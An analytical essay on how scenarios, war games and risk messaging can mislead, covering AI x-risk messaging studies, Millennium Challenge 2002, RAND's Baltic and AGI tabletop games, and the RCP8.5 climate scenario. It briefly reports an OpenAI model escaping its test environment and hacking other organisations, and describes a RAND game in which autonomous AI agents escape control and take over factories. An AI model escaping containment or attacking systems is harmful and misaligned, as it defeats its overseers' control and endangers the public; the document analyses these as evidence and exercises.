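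To keep scenarios sober, Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", with no heroic assumptions about technology and no events beyond existing political and organisational capabilities. This rule favours futures close to the present, which, like dramatic ones, can seem more likely than they are because they are easy to picture. AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade before forecasters in 2021 had expected. A planner who followed the rule strictly in 2020 would have had trouble including that in a scenario.

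Critics of talk about human extinction often claim that it distracts from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this claim and quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made it, under a headline against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

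The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect, and its participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

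This is good evidence against the charge that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. It doesn't show whether legislators or editors are distracted. A survey participant can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament that spends a week on one has a week less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge a problem with their capability question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A reader who learned only that a catastrophe was possible could have given a higher answer without thinking it any more probable.

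### What fear does

Fear persuades people modestly. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Messages designed to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw one ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the danger, and the researchers found no conditions under which frightening people backfired. They measured whether people moved in the intended direction, not whether they ended up with accurate beliefs.

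*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation that studied 1,200 Americans, found that fear and the credibility of the message mattered most in raising people's estimates of the risk. Fear also increased support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation seemed to depend more on convincing people that the rules would work than on frightening them.

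Alarming material can change opinions in one sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and large social harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. Their opinions on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

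The change in views of AI's social effect is the more reliable finding, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. On safety testing they answered different questions each time, and Hou and colleagues didn't compare them with a group that had read something else, so some of that change may come from the different questions. In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms, and the wording made little difference.

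In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

But people chose their answers from broad bands, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them. People also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so their answers are not estimates for a world with regulation. The audience had chosen to attend, and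 Soares had an interest in the result. He also offered arguments as well as a story, and if those arguments were good, people were right to raise their answers.

Warnings about extinction have done poorly in tests of what makes people act, as opposed to what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research organisation, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

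A low score here doesn't mean that people think extinction is unlikely, because they may believe in the danger but see nothing they can do about it, whereas they can go to a meeting about a data centre. The low score is still evidence against the idea that a story about the end of humanity is enough by itself to start a public panic.

The form of the story matters as well. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that used several accounts of harm from AI. Readers found the one about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent most compelling, even though it was invented and the others came from news reports. That is awkward for anyone who wants public concern to follow the evidence.

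Campaigners now test their messages before using them. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious showed messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It recommended starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and ending with future catastrophe. Hearing about the real incident first can make the forecast seem more credible.

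The incident is some evidence about future catastrophe, but how much depends on what happened in it, not on its place in the sequence. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to groups that survey people to find whatever messages will turn them against AI. The objection is fair if the groups choose messages for their effect, regardless of accuracy. If they choose among accurate messages, they are like a doctor looking for the clearest way to explain a diagnosis. The same distinction applies to an AI company that tests which reassurances best calm its customers.

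## War games whose rules decide the result

A war game can convince people who would distrust a written scenario, because its result appears to come from the players' decisions. But the sponsor controls the rules and can use them to decide the result. Suppose a navy wants a game to show that its new frigates can defend a port. It can start the game with the frigates already in position, forbid the enemy to use submarines, and assume that the frigates' untested missiles hit nine times out of ten. If the enemy sinks a frigate anyway, the judges can rule that it was only damaged, or the director can restart the game from the previous morning. The navy can then leave the sinking out of its report.

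Organisers of honest games do most of these things too, because every game needs a starting point and limits on what the enemy can do. A sponsor misleads people when it claims to have discovered something that the rules had already fixed.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for getting the American armed services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people at nine training sites and 17 simulation centres. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. Such operations were meant to end a war quickly through detailed knowledge of the enemy and a precise combination of military, economic and political pressure. *Millennium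 Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) gives the hypothesis that the forces of 2007 could do this "against a determined 2007 enemy".

The American side, Blue, had 350 players. The enemy side, Red, had 90 and represented a rogue commander in a Gulf state. General William Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red because he considered him "a devious sort of guy", as Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge*. Kernan told reporters beforehand that Red could win.

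Van Riper wrote his account in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he finished three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024 after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it. The process took eleven years and included reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

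By Van Riper's account, the organisers helped Blue from the start by beginning the game with its aircraft carrier group and the advance parties of its army and air force already in the Gulf. Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from unmarked merchant ships while Blue's forces were arriving, but the control group, which acted as judge, did not allow it. Red also had to supply detailed evidence for every weapon it wanted, while Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including a laser carried on an aircraft. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

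The control group also barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because it lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. It rewrote this rule twice in the first week, and the final version allowed Blue but not Red to start a land battle at night.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. The real United States had recently announced a policy of attacking threats before they could strike, so Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. Together they overwhelmed the fleet's defensive radar. By Zenko's account they sank 19 ships, including the carrier, and Van Riper said it was over in five or perhaps ten minutes. (A news report excerpted by OODA Loop puts the number at 16.)

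Kernan told the control group to refloat the fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface ships had worked out the damage from the simulation, but the group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that the group reached this figure by working back from the ships Blue needed to continue.

The sinking was not a fair test of the fleet either. In the transcript of a question session that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan explains that the simulation copied the positions of real ships, which had to use training lanes near the coast. Blue's virtual fleet so appeared within sight of the enemy shore, although the navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated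 defences because the defences kept attacking civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report describes another fault, which stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, but this correction does not account for the fleet's position. People who retell the story as proof that speedboats can sink the US Navy also rely on a condition the organisers set, though in this case by accident.

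Despite these faults, the exercise did show that Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming, even though it was testing a new intelligence system meant to give them a detailed understanding of the enemy. Nine days before play began, an intelligence summary noted that Red seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile strike on a valuable ship. The day before Blue's deadline expired, Red flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of its attack aircraft and saw no reaction. Cash told reporters that the intelligence system had "obviously" failed. The fleet's position has little bearing on whether the staff read these signs correctly, just as the judges' favouritism in the rigged game had no bearing on the missing fuel.

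### How Blue won

Kernan had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing, but Red's air defences were in the way. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, a retired colonel who worked for him outside the game. Red had to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and the control group planned to switch off any that survived. Red was also not allowed to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops.

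Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded, and the director refused, saying this did not suit Van Riper's character. Cash later gave the same explanation. Van Riper said the character, as the command had written it, clearly would have used the weapons.

Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser. He told the *Army Times*, in an article quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), that he did not want to put the colonel in a moral dilemma.

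The control group then scripted more of the events. Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue's surveillance also could not find Red's commander. From 5 August the control group scripted his location each day until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as planned. A reader told only that Blue found and killed the enemy leader would naturally take this as evidence that the new intelligence system worked.

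### The command's defence

Kernan argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an ordinary exercise. The command had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and some of the armed forces were busy in Afghanistan. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or landed somewhere else. They could do neither in the experiment, so stopping when the fleet sank would have wasted the troops' time and left other ideas untested.

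This is a good reason to refloat the ships. According to the report that OODA Loop excerpts, Van Riper himself expected a reset after the sinking, as had happened in earlier games. The landing also produced useful results. A commander flying across the country stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and officers, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. That result depended little on whether the enemy was allowed to shoot.

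The hypothesis about a determined enemy is different, because testing it requires an enemy who can resist. The need to continue justifies the restart, but it does not justify counting what happened afterwards as evidence that Blue could win. Having the aircraft for only 36 hours also does not seem to explain the scripted death of Red's commander more than a week later. The command might have done better to keep the landing on its timetable and continue the simulated war separately, with Red free to act. Kernan suggested something similar when he said he would prefer to test such ideas in simulation, where organisers can stop, go back and try again.

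The command's claims about the results varied. According to Zenko, senior officials stressed at press conferences that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. Yet Kernan told reporters in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and the new intelligence system was not one of the two. Myers, an analyst at the command, wrote that the exercise had made "significant progress in validating several new concepts", but that American forces could not yet fight this way on the desired scale.

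Kernan denied that the command had decided anything in advance, but the command's own final report, unpublished for years, contradicts him. In a passage Zenko quotes, the command admitted that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". It added that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory. If Blue was bound to win whether or not the concepts worked, its victory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that they worked.

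Van Riper was not neutral either. He was a well-known sceptic of the new concepts and, in Zenko's view, set out to expose them, so his judgements about motive warrant some caution. But he and the command agree about the scripting.

The players nevertheless learned from the game. Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and by his own estimate he later set up at least 20 red teams. The public mostly heard that the exercise was rigged, because Van Riper's complaints reached the *Army Times* within days. The leak prevented much of the false confidence that the official victory might have produced.

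In Unified Vision 2001, an earlier game that attracted less attention, Van Riper played a landlocked regional power with 21 deeply buried ballistic missiles. The control group told him that the United States had destroyed all of them, although the commander of the US side never knew where they were. The control group had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game supported its ideas about warfare. Van Riper complained, and somebody promised him that the next year's game would be honest.

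Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan in a war game and lost several aircraft carriers, according to an October 2002 U.S. Naval Institute article. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. In the battle, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

### The Baltic games

War games can also cause alarm. In 2014 and 2015 RAND simulated a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, using a board game with maps, counters and dice. Shlapak and Johnson, in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, report that Russian forces always reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the capitals of Estonia and Latvia, within 60 hours. They recommended about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, which "might prevent" such a quick defeat.

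An article reposted by Small Wars Journal gave the range as 36 to 60 hours, but IBTimes UK's headline, *Russia could overrun Nato's Baltic forces 'within 36 hours'*, gave only the shortest time. Regnier, who has studied the war games, notes that people credit them with influencing NATO's decision to send troops to the region.

In May 2016 the analyst Michael Kofman attacked RAND's game and the case for sending more troops, in an essay subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love NATO's Crushing Defeat by Russia". He later wrote in War on the Rocks that he had wanted to turn "one-sided policy advocacy" into a more substantive discussion. Replying to Kofman (2016), in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, the RAND researchers reduced the critics' case to three general arguments. Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues (2016), in *In Defense of a Wargame*, list them as follows:

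- Russia had used force against Georgia and Ukraine, but that was no reason to think it would attack members of NATO.
- Strengthening NATO's eastern defences could bring about the war they were meant to prevent.
- The harder threat was a series of small incursions, each too limited for NATO to agree on a response.

None of these arguments disputes how quickly Russian tanks would reach Riga. They concern whether Russia would invade, what it would do instead, and how it would react to more NATO troops. The probability that a capital falls is:

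P(capital falls) = P(Russia invades) × P(capital falls, if Russia invades)

The games provide evidence only about the second number on the right. To use invented figures, if that number is 90% and the yearly chance of an invasion is 1%, the yearly risk is 0.9%. If the yearly chance of an invasion is 10%, the risk is 9%. A reader could therefore accept all the results of RAND's games and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten.

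RAND's researchers had a reason to connect the two numbers. They argued that NATO's weakness invited an attack, so a real invasion might be more likely if NATO would lose as quickly as it did in the games. The games could not test that argument because they began after Russia had decided to invade.

The Baltic games were still better evidence than Millennium Challenge. NATO's forces began at a disadvantage because they had one in reality. RAND ran the game several times, with a wide range of experts on both sides, and judged from the results that a larger NATO force would probably do better. That suggests the rules did not guarantee a Russian victory whatever NATO did. Kofman's charge of advocacy would matter more if RAND had settled on its recommendation before playing, but his complaint about one-sidedness does not show that it had. The 36-hour headline is easier to fault, because it presented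 the worst result as the main one.

### Games about AI

RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises about AGI called "Day After AGI". By autumn 2025 its researchers had held 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios. Girven, who described the series for RAND, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

One of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, is about AI systems that escape human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, 15 of them junior. One group had one official among its 12 players, and another had 11 players, all officials. In each session, which lasted about two hours, the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a RAND facilitator played the National Security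 Advisor.

In the first half of RAND's war game, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. RAND wrote both halves beforehand, so nothing the players decided in the first half could stop the agents in the second.

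Players spent much of the first half debating who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly do both, so players in every session asked for better ways to trace an attack. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

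Once the groups knew about the AI agents, they all wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and to counterattack. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed how to keep the public from panicking. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

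Four groups with very different members all ran into the same problem with attribution. A government could work on that problem before any crisis, and the work would also help with an ordinary Chinese or terrorist cyberattack. The evidence is weaker on whether the players' plans would succeed, because nobody worked out what a shutdown or a counterattack would have achieved. RAND had also prepared courses of action for the players to discuss, which probably influenced what they asked for.

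The sessions provide no evidence about how likely a robot insurgency is, because the script makes the AI agents escape every time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what form a loss of control might take, and say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be very large. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, given how far the agents had spread. A headline such as "Officials fear US could not stop rogue AI" would be accurate about what some players said, but RAND chose how far the agents spread. If RAND had confined them to one data centre, the same players might have left reassured, and their reassurance would have been no more justified than the fear.

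RAND paid for this work partly with gifts from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded research on the dangers of AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings. As with company warnings, the funding is a reason to look carefully at how the scenario was chosen.

Another of RAND's scenarios, Two Moonshots, shows how much can depend on who plays. China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built it and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of the game. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A vote count in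 such a game would therefore mostly reflect RAND's choice of players.

The choice of crisis can also influence which remedy participants favour. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That may be excellent advice, but they had just spent two hours imagining a pandemic, which probably made them more likely to favour it. RAND would have to ask them about both pandemics and cyberattacks to find out whether they would rank biological surveillance and early warning above cyber defences.

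Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from a different group of researchers, gives players more influence over the outcome. Teams representing governments and AI companies choose strategies as the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They reported that races to build AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

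Players can make and break agreements, so the game can show something about how people behave under competitive pressure. But its designers and facilitators decide what the technology can do and how dangerous it is to hurry. If racing often ends in disaster, that may reflect their assumptions as much as the players' choices. A designer who believed safety was easy could write rules under which the fastest team usually saved the world, and the results of 43 games played under those rules would look just as consistent.

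Changing one assumption at a time would help show which results come from the script and which come from the players' behaviour. Smith and colleagues plan further sessions of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or have better-protected infrastructure from the start. If groups that can trace the attack still can't agree on what to do, attribution was not the main obstacle.

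## Presenting the worst case as the expected case

Suppose a coastal town asks an engineer how much damage floods could do this century. She studies an extreme rise in sea level to find out which pumps and roads would fail, and estimates that it would cause $100 million of damage. Her estimate of the expected damage, which accounts for the small chance of that extreme, is $30 million. A sea wall would cost $40 million and reduce the expected damage to $10 million, so it would save $20 million, which is less than it costs. If a councillor copies the $100 million into a leaflet under the heading "If we do nothing", the wall appears to save $90 million.

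The councillor changed none of the engineer's figures. He relabelled a worst-case scenario as a baseline scenario, and that inflated both the damage residents expect and the apparent benefit of acting:

apparent benefit = damage in the baseline − damage with the policy

The leaflet would leave readers expecting the flood, even though the town may still have a reason to build the wall. An expert quoted by E&E News, defending the study of worst cases, points out that people buy insurance against outcomes they don't expect.

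Much the same thing happened in climate research to a scenario called RCP8.5, on which researchers based thousands of studies.

### How scientists chose RCP8.5

Climate models need figures for future greenhouse gases. Researchers used to get them by writing scenarios about population, wealth and technology, then working out the emissions. By 2005 they needed new scenarios, and climate modellers did not want to wait years for them. Scenario researchers therefore picked four pathways from the existing literature that the modellers could run immediately, and left the social and economic stories for later. They called these Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, and named each one after the change it produces in the Earth's energy balance by 2100. In RCP8.5, the highest of the four, that change is 8.5 watts per square metre.

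According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, modellers cared little about why emissions followed a given path and wanted a low, a middle and a high case. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, add two technical reasons for including such a high case. It made new results comparable with those from earlier generations of scenarios, and it produced a signal strong enough to stand out from natural climate variability.

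When RCP8.5 was introduced, its emissions were higher than those in about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy. Some of those scenarios had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead the work on both the old scenarios and their replacements, calls RCP8.5 a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" in McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), *Factcheck*. According to the Manila Bulletin (2026), Keywan Riahi, lead author of the 2011 paper that introduced RCP8.5, also told reporters that the high-end case was not the path scientists expected.

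To reach 8.5 watts, the scenario needed coal use to grow fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions to roughly triple. In it, people turned coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. Pielke and Ritchie give a sixfold increase in coal use per person, which would mean an even larger total. These assumptions seemed less strange in 2011 than they do now, because global emissions had risen by 30% in ten years and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

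In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5.

### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways designed as a baseline. The other three included climate policy. Researchers who wanted to know what would happen without such policy therefore had only RCP8.5 to use, and could easily treat the gap between it and a lower pathway as the effect of the policy.

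The designers of the four pathways had warned against this. Each pathway came from a different model, with its own assumptions about the economy and population. *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) quotes the designers' statement that the high pathway "cannot be used as a no-climate-policy reference scenario for the other RCPs".

The US National Climate Assessment, an official report on climate risks, estimated the value of climate action by comparing costs under RCP8.5 with costs under RCP4.5. Liebreich points out in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that RCP8.5 has 12.3 billion people in 2100, while RCP4.5 has 8.7 billion. With 3.6 billion more people, more would be exposed to floods and heatwaves whatever the temperature. Part of the apparent benefit of cutting emissions therefore came from the difference in population.

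Pielke reports that RCP8.5 accounted for about a third of all references to the pathways in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and for more than half in the 2018 US assessment. Pielke and Ritchie counted almost 7,200 papers that used it, published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. Newspapers reported the results. Pielke wrote in a May 2026 post that the Dutch daily *De Volkskrant* had audited its own coverage and found 54 articles about RCP8.5 studies.

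These counts measure how widely people used the scenario, not how often they misused it. They include papers that call RCP8.5 an extreme case as well as papers that call it the expected future.

Critics and defenders disagree about who labelled the scenario "business as usual". Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC. NASA scientists replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* that neither the IPCC's recent reports nor the US assessment used the term, though they granted that the scenario's original description did. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Inside Climate News (*Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*) that scientists and experts on energy and policy had simplified an "unlikely high-risk future" into business as usual, and that the media then amplified it. He also worried that this could lead to defeatism,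 because cutting emissions looks harder when the starting point is so high.

Such comparisons are still made without the label. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) wrote, under a heading about the "staggeringly high" cost of inaction, that the EU's economy could be 7% smaller by 2100 on a high-warming path than on a 1.5°C path. The figure may be right, but a reader would take it as the loss from doing nothing more. To estimate that loss, the Commission would have to replace the high-warming path with the one that current policies put the world on.

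### The critics and their critics

In a 2017 paper, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, and called the return to coal it required "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the issue to a wider audience in *Nature* in January 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and wrote that RCP8.5 became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

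These two criticisms differ on whether people can take any credit for avoiding RCP8.5. They can take some if cheap solar power and climate policy ruled it out, but not if coal on that scale was never available. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank where Pielke works, accuses Hausfather and Peters of turning Ritchie's finding into a story about progress. It points out that coal use per person had been flat over the long term, so a sixfold rise was always a poor guess. The scientists who took the scenario more seriously were looking at a shorter record, in which emissions followed RCP8.5 until about 2015.

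Climate scientists resisted the 2020 article. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece had already used similar work by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. That was a fair criticism of the opinion piece, but it is irrelevant to whether the label was accurate. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term but found the change "not very substantive".

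Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts*, defended RCP8.5 as the best choice for studying impacts up to 2050, partly because it was closest to past emissions. This argument is weaker for studies that run to 2100, because much of the scenario's implausible coal use comes late in the century.

In 2021 Pielke and Ritchie called the misuse of scenarios one of this century's "most significant failures of scientific integrity", and compared it to hundreds of breast-cancer studies that researchers had carried out on skin-cancer cells by mistake. Chris Field, a climate scientist at Stanford, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, answered with three arguments:

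- Researchers had always described RCP8.5 as a path with heavy use of fossil fuels and no climate policy, and this description "remains 100% accurate".
- People need a no-policy scenario to compare policies with, even after the world has left that path. Calling it business as usual is imprecise, but that isn't a failure of integrity.
- The world is moving away from RCP8.5 partly because scientists communicated the danger well.

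The description in the first argument is accurate, but it fits every other baseline in the literature too. Calling one of them "business as usual" implies that the world is on that path, and Field and McNutt concede that RCP8.5 may not be even the most likely high-emissions path. Their second argument works for comparing two runs of the same model, but not for comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5, which assume different populations. The third may be partly true, since people can prevent what a warning predicts by acting on it. But most baselines were below RCP8.5 to begin with, so the world would probably have ended up below it even if nobody had listened.

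Their argument about integrity is stronger. One of the NASA scientists wrote that she was using RCP8.5 at the time without believing in it, because she wanted to know what happens as the planet passes particular temperatures. Modellers also abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide in some experiments, and nobody treats that as a forecast.

### Poor communication or promotion

The mislabelling could have happened without bad faith. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, blame it partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Pielke and Ritchie's 2021 study similarly found many causes that reinforced one another, including the shared naming scheme, which made the four pathways look like levels on a single scale. Pielke adds that extreme results attract journals, press offices and reporters.

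Elsewhere Pielke does point to promoters. The Risky Business Project (2014) published a report on the economic risks of climate change to the United States. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, Henry Paulson, a former Treasury secretary, and the financier Tom Steyer chaired the project. Each gave $500,000, according to a summary of Pielke's argument that Heins reposted, and the aim was to make the climate threat feel "real, immediate and potentially devastating to the business world". The report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory".

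In *Climate Cooking*, Pielke traces how the work then entered scientific research. It was the basis for 11 talks at the largest annual meeting of climate researchers. A 2016 paper in *Science* from the same project then compared RCP8.5, which it presented as business as usual, with RCP2.6, which represented the strongest emissions cuts. Pielke thinks this was a route into the US National Climate Assessment.

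The stated aim suggests that the sponsors had settled on their conclusion beforehand, and the phrase about business as usual would have led readers to expect too much warming. It is harder to show that the sponsors chose RCP8.5 to alarm people. It was the only no-policy pathway in the standard set, so an impartial economist who wanted one in 2014 would have chosen it too. The choice is therefore almost no evidence of an ulterior motive.

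The project also can't have started the problem, since RCP8.5 had been the set's only baseline since 2011, but it may well have made the problem worse. Finding out how much would require checking how many later papers took the label from Risky Business and how many took it from the scenario's own literature.

Some pressure towards high baselines is older than both. When the IPCC published scenarios without likelihoods in 2000, some environmental groups objected that readers could take them to show emissions falling modestly without any climate policy. Pielke and Ritchie take this from a 2012 review by van Vuuren and colleagues. The groups worried that a low baseline would weaken people's motivation, which is a poor reason to prefer a high one.

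### The retirement of RCP8.5

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published on 7 April 2026. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the updated version of RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

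They call a scenario "plausible" if its likelihood is non-negligible, which is a stricter test than the planners' usual one of whether it can happen. They admit that this judgement is subjective and give no probabilities. However, they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because they designed the extremes to push the limits of what is plausible.

The new set of scenarios has no baseline without climate policy, so readers can't easily mistake any of them for business as usual. The medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place, while the high one assumes that governments roll them back. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that even the medium scenario is not a "most likely" one.

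The April paper contained provisional figures. The team released the final emissions data on 1 September, and Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Assumption | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | No climate policy, heavy coal use | about 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
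| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |
| Very low | Warming returns close to 1.5°C by 2100 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5°C) |

The top of the range had barely moved in the three previous generations of scenarios, which all reached between 4.6°C and 4.9°C.

### How much of the fall was progress

It is tempting to subtract the medium scenario from RCP8.5 and credit the world with the difference. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, comes close to this with a headline that continues "because action is making a difference". Hausfather, Peters and Forster worked out a better figure in May 2026, with the provisional estimate of 2.8°C for the medium scenario. The average of the published baselines was about 3.5°C, and RCP8.5 reached about 4.5°C:

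- Measured from RCP8.5: 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C
- Measured from the average baseline: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

The remaining 1.0°C is the difference between the worst case and the average baseline. The world was probably never heading for that extra degree, so avoiding it should not count as progress. Someone who measures from RCP8.5 makes the progress look almost two and a half times as large as it was, as the councillor did with the sea wall.

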